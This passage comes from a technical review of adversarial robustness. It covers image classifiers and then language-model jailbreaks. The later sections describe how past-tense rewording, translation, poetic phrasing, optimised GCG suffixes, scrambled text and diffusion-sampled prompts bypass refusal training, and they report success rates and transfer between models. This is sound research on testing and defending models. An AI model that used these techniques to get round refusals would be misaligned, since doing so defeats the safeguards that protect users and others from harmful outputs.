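For a numerical case, take a million coordinates, each with a signal of $+1$ or $-1$ and noise of size $\sigma=20$. A direct calculation for the averaging rule gives these numbers:

| Largest change per coordinate, $\varepsilon$ | Examples needed for at most 1 per cent error |
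|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 1 |
| 0.25 | 26 |
| 0.5 | about 100 |

Doubling $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the number of training examples required, as the formula predicts. When the rule is learned from a single example, an adversarial change of about 0.06 per coordinate makes it wrong half the time, even though random noise of size 20 hardly affects its accuracy.

The noise in the training example leaves an error of about 20 in each coordinate of $w$. The noise in a new input is independent of those errors, so the products of the two largely cancel over a million coordinates. An attacker, however, can use $w$ to choose the sign of each change so that every coordinate pushes $w\cdot x$ in the same direction. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, the attack moves $w\cdot x$ by about 4 million, while the signal contributes 1 million. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the errors in $w$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt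 n$, so $n$ has to grow with $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. At the highest noise level the theorem allows, $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$.

The lower bound needs a different argument because it must hold for every learning method. Suppose that $\mu$ is random, and let $\bar z$ be the best estimate of it after $n$ noisy examples. Given the data, new positive inputs come from a cloud centred on $\bar z$ and negative ones from an identical cloud centred on $-\bar z$. If no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the attacker can subtract $\bar z$ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. The coordinates of $\bar z$ have a typical size of $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest is about $\sqrt{2\log d}$ times that, which explains the logarithm in the bound.

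This argument is rather weak in the numerical case. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, it proves that three examples are too few for any method, whereas averaging needs about 100, and the best possible method could need any number in between. The theorem does establish how the requirement grows with $d$. At the highest noise level, a hundredfold increase in $d$ multiplies the number of examples needed for robustness by about ten, ignoring the logarithmic factor, while ordinary accuracy still takes one example.

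The attack in this proof depends on the training data but not on the classifier, so the same shift defeats any model trained on those $n$ examples. A shortage of data alone can therefore create attacks that transfer between models.

How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all exactly $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed to become robust, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

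Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a task where robust accuracy needs exponentially more data than ordinary accuracy. Every coordinate but the last is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and a table with no pattern assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign reveals the label. A rule that uses only this coordinate is always right until an attacker sets it to zero, after which the label can only be found from the table. With 23 coordinates, the table has about 4.2 million entries. A training set of 50,000 examples reveals at most 1.2 per cent of them, so robust accuracy is on average at most 50.6 per cent. The full table would be a perfectly robust classifier, but nobody could learn it from so few examples.

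Prach and Lampert found a milder form of the same structure in the photographs of CIFAR-10. They removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2 per cent of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85 per cent of test images correctly. Small perturbations can overwrite such faint features, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them. The 16 directions with the most variance were enough to fit the training images robustly, but an ordinary network that used only these classified just 43 per cent of test images correctly.

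### Longer training and smaller datasets

The image experiments broadly agree with the theory. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 digit images, Schmidt and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy levels off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a network provably classifies correctly under any attack up to a given size. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points, while extra computation on the same images helped much less.

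Adversarial training that goes on too long can make a model less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked a CIFAR-10 classifier through adversarial training. Its error on attacked test images fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Ordinary deep learning seldom shows this pattern, since test performance usually keeps improving after the network fits its training set.

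Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and none clearly beat stopping training early. With early stopping, the original method of adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer algorithm that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. The 43.2 per cent figure is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest test error at any point in training. Even that error means about 57 per cent accuracy under attack, some 30 points below the ordinary accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues measured. Training for too long therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

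With very little data, adversarial training can leave a model less robust than ordinary training does. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier. One coordinate of the input carries the label, at $+r/2$ or $-r/2$, the others are noise, and there are fewer examples than noise coordinates. The attacker moves the informative coordinate by up to $\epsilon_{\text{te}}$. If the inner loop uses changes of up to $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$, the error under attack is

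$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}}{\tilde\varphi}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tilde\varphi$ depends on the data and the test attack but not on $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$. A stronger attack in training therefore always raises the error. With 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples, noise of size 1, $r=12$ and test attacks of size 4.5, the formula gives an error of about 2 per cent after ordinary training and 30 per cent after adversarial training at the same strength.

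Adversarial training in this setting amounts to moving every training point towards the boundary between the classes and then separating the moved points. The informative coordinate separates the moved points less well, so the classifier relies more on accidental patterns in the noise. The classifier becomes less sensitive to attacks but makes more errors when there is no attack, and the second effect outweighs the first.

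Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in photographs. When an attacker could darken or brighten pictures of birds, adversarial training did harm with fewer than about 200 training images and helped with more. Early stopping did not eliminate the harm. They claim this result only for what they call directed attacks, which visibly remove information about the correct class, as a black patch or motion blur does. Most image research examines imperceptible changes instead.

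### Generated images

The natural remedy is more data. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the original 50,000 images reached 57.14 per cent robust accuracy, and the same network reached 65.87 per cent when also trained on images from the web. Unless noted, these figures and those in the rest of this section are for attacks that change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The web images came from a collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures.

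In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the web images with artificial ones. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step, on the same 50,000 images. They labelled the generated pictures with an ordinary classifier, then used a mixture of these and the originals for adversarial training. With 100 million generated pictures, robust accuracy rose to 66.10 per cent, slightly above the result with real web images.

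This success is surprising because the generator was trained only on photographs that the classifier also had. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to any procedure that starts from the same $n$ examples, including one that trains a generator first. The improvement therefore means that CIFAR-10 classifiers had not reached such a limit, and that the 50,000 photographs contained more information about robustness than adversarial training had extracted.

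Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images help if they are varied and do not merely repeat the training set. Mixup, an older technique, blends pairs of training images. The researchers searched for each blended image's closest match among training images, test images and other blends, and 90 per cent of the matches were training images. For images from the diffusion model, 29 per cent of the closest matches were training images and 29 per cent were test images.

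They also prove that, for a classifier of unlimited capacity and with correct labels, the generator can depart from the true distribution as long as every region of realistic images has some probability of appearing. They call this condition sufficient coverage. To test it, they made 99 per cent of the training images blurry random samples and took the remaining 1 per cent from the distribution used in the test. Robust accuracy rose as that 1 per cent included more of the ten classes. Large networks benefited most, and at full coverage the largest scored 17 points higher than the smallest. Real classifiers have limited capacity, so both coverage and realism matter.

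Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer generator and 50 million generated images to reach 70.69 per cent robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack. Generated data also removed robust overfitting. Without generated images, robust accuracy fell by about 9 points from its peak to the end of training, but the fall was negligible with 500,000 or more. Beyond 500,000, adding images helped little unless the network or the training time also grew. For one network with a fixed training time, going from 500,000 to 50 million images raised robust accuracy only from about 62.8 to 64.5 per cent.

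The source of a generator's training data can matter more than the number of images it supplies. Wang and colleagues compared two generators, each supplying a million images, on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes taken from the larger ImageNet. Robust accuracy was 21.56 per cent in earlier work without generated data, 23.40 per cent with the generator trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30 per cent with the one trained on all of ImageNet. The two runs also mixed original and generated images in different proportions, but the large difference between them suggests that most of the benefit came from photographs outside the original training set.

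Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pushed the approach further, to 300 million distinct generated images.

| Source | Generated images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier best, as Gowal and colleagues report it | none | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 1 million | 63.58 |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 66.10 |
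| Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 73.71 |

The rows also differ in training time, generator and network, so the table does not isolate the effect of quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues separated these factors by training over 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitting a formula to the results. For a generator of perfect quality it has the form

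$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The fit predicts a ceiling of about 90 per cent robust accuracy, roughly what people achieve on the same attacked images. Reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but the returns are clearly diminishing.

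The record had barely moved by October 2026. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, still gives 74 per cent as the state of the art for CIFAR-10. It reports that generated images also improve certified models, by up to 8 points, but concludes that the approach probably cannot scale indefinitely.

### From photographs to prompts

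Some of this carries over to language models. Robust overfitting does not in principle depend on pixels, and the lists of harmful requests are tiny compared with image datasets. Hu and colleagues used about 100 behaviours, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. A low loss on attacked training prompts is therefore weak evidence about new prompts. However, the comparison may overstate the shortage, because a language model learns from an enormous amount of text before refusal training, while most of these image classifiers were trained from scratch. The harm that Clarysse and colleagues found also does not seem to outweigh the benefit in language models. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, adding attacks to refusal training roughly halved the success rate of an attack that writes the start of the answer.

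Generated data can also help with text, but how much it helps depends on the generator's training data. A generator trained only on a list of harmful requests can reduce the finite-sample error, but the selection error remains because the generator learns to write requests like those the list's writers chose. The TinyImageNet comparison suggests that a generator with broader training data could help more. Hu and colleagues' distributional adversarial training applies this idea to text by sampling prompts from a generative model of prompts and responses.

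Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is a poor guide to failures on reworded requests. It concerns a small change to each coordinate of an input, which is reasonably close to what CAT does to embeddings, although CAT limits the length of the change to each token's vector instead. A request reworded in the past tense is an ordinary prompt with no perturbation added, so a model that answers it has failed at $\varepsilon=0$. The theorem describes models that do well at $\varepsilon=0$ and badly under attack, so it cannot explain this failure.

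Text also resembles the black-and-white digits more than the colour photographs. Replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding would undo a small enough embedding attack without any training, just as rounding does for MNIST. It would not undo a rewording, because a rewording already consists of valid tokens. Brau and colleagues mention one robustness guarantee designed for text, which measures distance in token edits. A translation lies far outside any small radius measured this way.

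The image results also assume that an attack leaves the correct label unchanged, which is sometimes untrue even for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Excluding these images raised the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

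There is no obvious limit on edits to a text that guarantees the correct response will stay the same. Replacing one word in "How do I kill a process?", an everyday computing question, can turn it into a request that a model should decline. During adversarial training, an edit can also make a harmful request harmless. If refusal is still treated as correct, the model learns to refuse a request it should answer. A larger set of allowed edits covers more of the rewordings that matter, but it also makes these labelling errors and over-refusal more likely.

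## What it means for an attack to lie within the distribution

Researchers give the same prompts opposite labels. Hu and colleagues call harmful requests in the past tense or in another language "in-distribution exploits". Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that past-tense requests often bypass refusal training, and they think this happens because such requests are out-of-distribution.

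Both descriptions are correct, because they refer to different distributions. Hu and colleagues mean natural language as a whole, where the past tense is common. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mean the refusal examples used in fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues use something like the second meaning in their introduction, where they place the same prompts just outside the model's training distribution. A past-tense request has a reasonable probability under $q$, the distribution of what people write, but little or none under $s$, the distribution behind the training prompts, and this kind of mismatch produces selection error.

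### Support and density

Even for a single distribution, "in-distribution" can refer to support, the set of prompts that can occur at all, or to density, how often they occur. Density is only informative for kinds of prompts, since almost any particular long sentence is extremely rare. Support excludes too little to be of much use, because people can type anything. Even gibberish suffixes now occur in human text, since researchers print them in their papers.

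In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) measured how often different grammatical forms occur in the fine-tuning data of three open model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3, using the last sentence of each English user prompt. Depending on the dataset and the stage of training, 59 to 87 per cent of these sentences were commands rather than questions, and 96 to 97 per cent were in the active voice. Questions and passives are therefore within the support, but passives in particular are rare. The counts cover all prompts, including harmless ones, so they describe the refusal examples only indirectly.

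A training experiment in the same paper suggests that density matters as well as support. Klerings and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on a mix in which about 1 per cent of the examples concerned safety. When all the safety examples were commands, the model complied at least once in ten attempts with none of the harmful requests phrased as commands, but with 85 per cent of the same requests phrased in the conditional. When they rewrote the safety examples in a variety of grammatical forms, the rate for conditionals fell to 8 per cent, but the rate for commands rose to 23 per cent. Klerings and colleagues describe this as a reduction of the worst case from 85 to 8 per cent, although the highest rate for any form after the change was 23 per cent. Commands were still within the support, but they had become less common among the refusals. Klerings and colleagues suspect that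 the rest of the training mix, mostly commands with helpful answers, also pushed the model towards obeying commands.

### Blind spots in image classifiers

The idea that adversarial training leaves gaps between its training examples is older than its use on chatbots. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, suspected that the method protects a test image only if the image resembles the training images. To measure resemblance, they passed each image $x$ through a neural network and took the vector $h(x)$ of activations from one of its later layers. The distance from a test image to the training set is then the average distance to its $k$ nearest training images $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ in this space:

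$$D(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert h(x)-h(x_{(i)})\big\rVert_2 .$$

They used $k=5$ and found that other values gave similar results.

Zhang and colleagues then attacked every test image that an adversarially trained classifier had labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded more often on images farther from the training set. Most MNIST digits were close to the training set and withstood the attack, and the successful attacks were concentrated among the more distant digits. Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, showed the same pattern. This correlation does not establish that distance causes the weakness, because unusual images may simply be harder to classify.

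A more direct test is to move the images on purpose. With pixel values running from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, Zhang and colleagues changed the contrast and background of each test image by computing

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta,$$

with $\alpha$ slightly below 1 and $\beta$ zero or slightly above. People still recognise the resulting digits easily, and so does the classifier. Zhang and colleagues call such an image a blind spot if it is far from the training data and a small further perturbation makes the classifier fail. The blind-spot attack consists of finding such an image and then perturbing it.

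The classifier was trained on MNIST to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. A change of 0.3 is relatively larger in a lower-contrast image, so Zhang and colleagues also counted successes under a stricter limit of $0.3\alpha$.

| Contrast $\alpha$ | Shift $\beta$ | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack success, limit 0.3 (%) | Attack success, limit $0.3\alpha$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
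| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3 | 75.2 | 15.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5 | 93.7 | 82.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4 | 94.9 | 52.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 95.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 82.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1 | 99.95 | 99.95 |

Accuracy barely changed, while attack success rose from 9.7 per cent to over 90 per cent in most settings. On Fashion-MNIST, the strongest shift raised attack success from 6.4 per cent to 62.6 per cent, or to 56.0 per cent under the stricter limit.

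Changing the contrast and background of an MNIST digit moves a black pixel by $0.5(1-\alpha)+\beta$, and the attack can then move it further, up to its limit. Attack success rises with the sum of this shift and the attack's limit, from 15 per cent at 0.32 to 52 per cent at 0.34, 75 per cent at 0.35 and about 94 per cent at 0.40. The classifier's protection therefore seems to end shortly beyond 0.3 from an ordinary digit, whether the attack or the grey background accounts for the distance. One would expect this from Pydi and Jog's theorem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack goes beyond the changes that adversarial training is meant to withstand. But a digit on a slightly grey background is still an ordinary digit, and a classifier in use would receive many of them.

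The distance $D$ was a poor detector of blind spots. Zhang and colleagues compared the distances of the original MNIST digits with those of digits at $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0$, and the two histograms were too similar to tell the groups apart reliably. Although $D$ tracked vulnerability among ordinary test images, it did not reveal a change that raised attack success from 9.7 to 98.6 per cent. A developer who used a similar distance to search for coverage gaps could overlook large ones.

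Blind spots are only partly like failures on reworded requests. The classifier still labels the grey digit correctly until someone perturbs it, but a chatbot may answer a past-tense request without any further attack.

### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

Hu and colleagues want to separate attacks that exploit the common data from attacks that exploit the quirks of one model. Let $q_{\text{all}}$ be the distribution of all natural prompts and responses, and let $h(y)=1$ if the response $y$ is harmful. The restricted distribution $q$ is then

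$$q(x,y)=\frac{q_{\text{all}}(x,y)\,\mathbf 1\{h(y)=1\}}{q_{\text{all}}(h(y)=1)},$$

and summing over all responses gives $q(x)$, the probability of the prompt $x$ among exchanges that end in a harmful response. A prompt is data-specific if $q(x)$ is high. The corresponding quantity for a model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\tilde p_\theta(x)=\sum_{y:\,h(y)=1}p_\theta(x,y).$$

Since developers train their models on much the same text, Hu and colleagues expect the models to agree on data-specific prompts:

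$$\tilde p_{\theta_j}(x)\approx q(x)\quad\text{for every model }j.$$

A model-specific prompt is unlikely to draw a harmful response in the data but likely to draw one from a particular model, and it seldom works on others:

$$q(x)<\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x),\qquad \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)\gg\tilde p_{\theta_2}(x).$$

The formula for $q(x)$ combines two things that are worth keeping apart. By the definition of conditional probability,

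$$q(x)=\frac{q_{\text{all}}(x)\,\Pr(\text{harmful response}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{harmful response})}.$$

The first factor is how common the prompt is, and the second is how often a harmful response follows it. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a thousandth of all prompts and draws a harmful response 10 per cent of the time, while another makes up a millionth and draws one 90 per cent of the time. The first kind is about 110 times as probable under $q$, although an attacker would much rather use the second. Hu and colleagues describe data-specific prompts in words as those likely to draw a harmful response, which matches only the second factor.

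The expected agreement between models also cannot hold exactly for models that refuse harmful requests. Refusal training is meant to push $\tilde p_\theta(x)$ far below $q(x)$ on those requests, so if a safety-trained model still agrees with the data on one of them, the training has failed there. Researchers also cannot easily check the formulas on an ordinary chatbot because, as Hu and colleagues note, such a model learns to predict responses from prompts and does not explicitly model the prompts. In practice, they rely on whether a prompt transfers to other models.

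### The transfer test

Hu and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 3 8B against five other models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B, Zephyr 7B and two hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, one with latent adversarial training and one with circuit breakers. They compared three kinds of attack: GCG suffixes; best-of-N, which randomly scrambles letters and capitals until some version works; and prompts sampled from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a likely prompt for a given response. The sampled prompts transferred much better than the other two kinds.

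*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in more detail. The paper shares three authors with Hu and colleagues' work. The GCG and PAIR prompts in the table were developed against the ordinary Llama 3 8B, while the other two methods used no target model.

| Attack success (%) | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3, latent adversarial training | Llama 3, circuit breakers | Llama 3, MixAT |
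|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 29 | 72 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| PAIR rewording | 41 | 66 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Scrambled text | 100 | 100 | 6 | 77 | 2 |
| Sampled prompts | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 88 |

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts, since PAIR made 20 per request and the last two methods made 2,000. Sampled prompts still did clearly better when each method had 100 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5, succeeding for 53 per cent of requests, compared with 13 per cent for scrambled text and 4 per cent for GCG. The results also depend on the judge, and the rate of 88 per cent against MixAT fell to 45 per cent when HarmBench's judge replaced StrongREJECT.

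An attack may also transfer between models for reasons other than occurring in natural language. In Schmidt and colleagues' statistical model, a shortage of training data was enough. Two chatbots may share a weakness because their developers used similar refusal examples.

### Hard cases

The past-tense question fits best. It is fluent, people often write such sentences, and it works on many independently trained models. But $q(x)$ is high only if harmful responses follow such questions in real text, and many questions about how people once did something have harmless historical answers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a hint of this in OpenAI's o1 models, which often answered the reworded requests with generic information that was less useful to an attacker.

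Whether a request in a language that is rare online lies within the distribution depends on whose prompts one samples. The language has low density in web text but is common in prompts from its speakers. Such a request is also far from English refusal examples, but this distance does not always make it dangerous. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training carried over between languages, though translation still defeats some models. They suggest that a model represents the same request similarly across languages but differently across tenses.

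Randomly scrambled letters fit neither of Hu and colleagues' categories. People often make a few typing errors but rarely write sentences with shuffled letters and random capitals, and there is no clear point at which one becomes the other. Hu and colleagues class the method as model-specific, but elsewhere in the paper they call it random and "model-unspecific". The second description fits the attack better, since it ignores the target and works on all the ordinary models that Lüdke and colleagues tested. It rarely works on the two models whose training included attacks on their internal vectors. The two definitions therefore don't cover prompts that people seldom write but many models mishandle.

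Verse may belong in that gap as well. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, without tailoring them to any model, and tried them on 25 models. The average success rate was 62 per cent. It was at least 70 per cent on 15 models but no more than 10 per cent on four, so "universal" is an exaggeration. To check that the effect did not depend on their own writing, they had a language model turn 1,200 benchmark requests into verse, which raised the average rate from 8 to 43 per cent. Poems and requests for dangerous instructions are both common in the text that models learn from, but poems that contain such requests are rare.

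There may be no sharp boundary around verse either. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) describes experiments that removed poetic devices from prompts written in verse. It reports that no single device was necessary or sufficient for the attack to work, and that refusals weakened as irregularities of style and vocabulary accumulated. A low attack success rate may not mean that a model is robust, because the model may have failed to understand the poem. Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models often refused more than larger ones from the same company, and they suggest that the smaller ones may not have understood the metaphors.

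Optimised suffixes transfer to some other models, even though they are the standard example of a model-specific attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GCG suffixes optimised on Vicuna, an open chatbot, broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47 per cent of requests and GPT-4o on 1 per cent. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so shared data may explain the higher rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. If so, the suffixes exploit a weakness that the two models share, even though a person would not write them.

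### How researchers infer membership

Nobody can compute $q_{\text{all}}(x)$, so researchers fall back on indirect evidence, and the most common kind is fluency. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built an explicit test from the frequencies of pairs of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text. For every window of eight tokens $w_1,\dots,w_8$, they calculate the perplexity

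$$\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7},$$

where $P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})$ is the share of occurrences of $w_{n-1}$ that $w_n$ follows. Rare pairs give a high perplexity. They set the threshold so that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text passes.

This filter stopped nearly all GCG suffixes in their original form. Boreiko and colleagues then let the search use only suffixes that pass. Averaged over ten models, GCG succeeded on 24 per cent of requests, compared with 28 per cent without the filter. The success rate of a stronger attack, which combines a fixed template with a randomly searched suffix, fell from 89 to 82 per cent. An attacker can thus use pairs of tokens that occur in ordinary text to build a suffix that nobody would write. Filtering by a language model's perplexity, which takes more context into account, worked no better in a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, although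 the attack needed more computation.

The filter also wrongly rejects requests that are natural in other languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests, it rejected 68.7 per cent of them in Finnish and 29.0 per cent in German, compared with 0.3 per cent in the original English. It rejected none of the Chinese requests, although the text it was built from is officially English only, so the score probably depends on how the tokeniser splits a language as well as on how common the language is.

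Lüdke and colleagues use low perplexity as evidence that their sampled prompts are data-specific. The prompts have about the same perplexity as ordinary chat prompts, but some of the printed examples begin mid-sentence or look like fragments of a web page. The prompts may be typical of the web text the generator learned from without being typical of what people type into a chatbot.

Fluency is not enough to make a prompt transfer. Lüdke and colleagues used an ordinary language model without safety training to write 2,000 paraphrases of each request. These broke the three hardened Llama models on 59, 41 and 20 per cent of requests, compared with 98, 100 and 88 per cent for sampled prompts. This supports the idea that a dangerous prompt must be likely given a harmful response, not just likely as text. The comparison isn't quite even, because a paraphrase has to preserve the request, while the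 generator starts only from the response and can produce a somewhat different question.

The best evidence that the data distribution matters comes from comparing generators trained on different amounts of text. Against the model with latent adversarial training, prompts from a generator trained on 580 billion tokens succeeded for 3 per cent of requests. The rate was 96 per cent with 2.3 trillion tokens and 98 per cent with 20 trillion. If the prompts exploited something unrelated to the data, a better model of the data should not help this much. However, Lüdke and colleagues give a second reason for the weakest generator's poor result, which is that it began as an ordinary left-to-right model.

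Lüdke and colleagues' theory leaves open which distribution the prompts belong to. It explains transfer by assuming that the generator and the target are both close to some reference distribution on the prompts that matter. They say this reference need not be the pretraining data and could even be the safety-trained target itself. This makes the theory more general, but it also means that successful transfer cannot show that a prompt is common in natural language.

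Claims that an attack lies outside the fine-tuning distribution can become circular when the main evidence is that the attack works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not inspect the refusal examples used to train commercial models such as GPT-4o. They infer that past-tense examples were missing because the models failed on past-tense requests, and because adding such examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning largely fixed the failures. The fine-tuning result is evidence, but extra examples could also help a model that had already seen a few. Klerings and colleagues avoid the circularity by counting grammatical forms in open datasets, but only the developers of commercial models can do this for their own data.

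## Failures on rephrased and translated requests

Gaps in the training data matter because a refusal learned in one wording does not always carry over to others. Putting a request in the past tense and translating it are two simple ways to test how far refusals generalize.

### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering ten categories of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one 20 times as a question about how people did it in the past. A request counted as broken if any of the 20 rewordings drew a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and AdvBench's rule for detecting refusals each judged the answers. As a control, they repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the percentage of requests broken.

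| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 judge) | Past tense (rule) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 32 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 61 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 68 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 41 | 70 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 66 | 80 | 42 |
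| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 73 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 79 | 94 |

R2D2 is the only adversarially trained model in the table, and it was the weakest even on direct requests. Training against GCG suffixes did not protect it from past-tense questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test Zephyr for comparison, so their results don't show whether that training helped a little, did nothing or made matters worse.

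The jump from 1 to 88 per cent for GPT-4o overstates the effect of the wording, because it also reflects 20 attempts per request. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57 per cent of requests, which is still a very large increase. For most models, the success rate began to level off after about ten attempts. With 100 attempts per request, GPT-4o failed on all 50 requests taken from AdvBench.

The rewording also changes more than the tense. It turns commands into questions, and it tends to make a request more general. Future-tense questions share both features, so the difference between the past and future columns is a better measure of what the past tense itself contributes. That difference is 48 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 27 for GPT-4o and 4 for R2D2. By the other two judges, R2D2 did slightly worse on the future tense than on the past. Its problem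 is therefore probably not the past tense. R2D2 had learned to refuse blunt commands and to answer polite questions, and both sets of rewordings consist of questions. (The paper's appendix prints the past-tense instructions where the future-tense ones should be. This is presumably a copying error, given how much the results differ.)

The judges agree on the direction of the effect but not its size. The Llama 3 judge, whose instructions require specific harmful details, counted far fewer answers as harmful than GPT-4 did. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse than R2D2 by the Llama 3 judge's count. The rule-based judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so it marked 34 per cent of GPT-4o mini's replies to direct requests as harmful, while both language-model judges marked 1 per cent. Llama 3 8B's low rates may partly reflect its system prompt, which stressed safety, while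 the other models kept their default prompts.

The attack worked almost every time on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, and less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain telltale words that trigger a refusal in any tense. The attack was also less effective on very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, which is awkward to rephrase as a question about the past.

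### Adding past-tense refusals

If the models failed because their refusal examples included none in the past tense, adding some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on the other 50. To limit over-refusal, they mixed in ordinary conversations, varying their number while keeping the 394 refusals fixed. Refusals made up 2 per cent of the mix with about 19,300 ordinary conversations and 30 per cent of the mix with about 900.

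| Share of refusals in the mix | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge (%) | Harmless borderline requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

The 74 per cent in the first row seems to cover all 100 requests rather than just the 50 in the test, because the same row of the original table contains odd-numbered percentages, which 50 requests cannot produce. The drop is large enough that the difference hardly matters.

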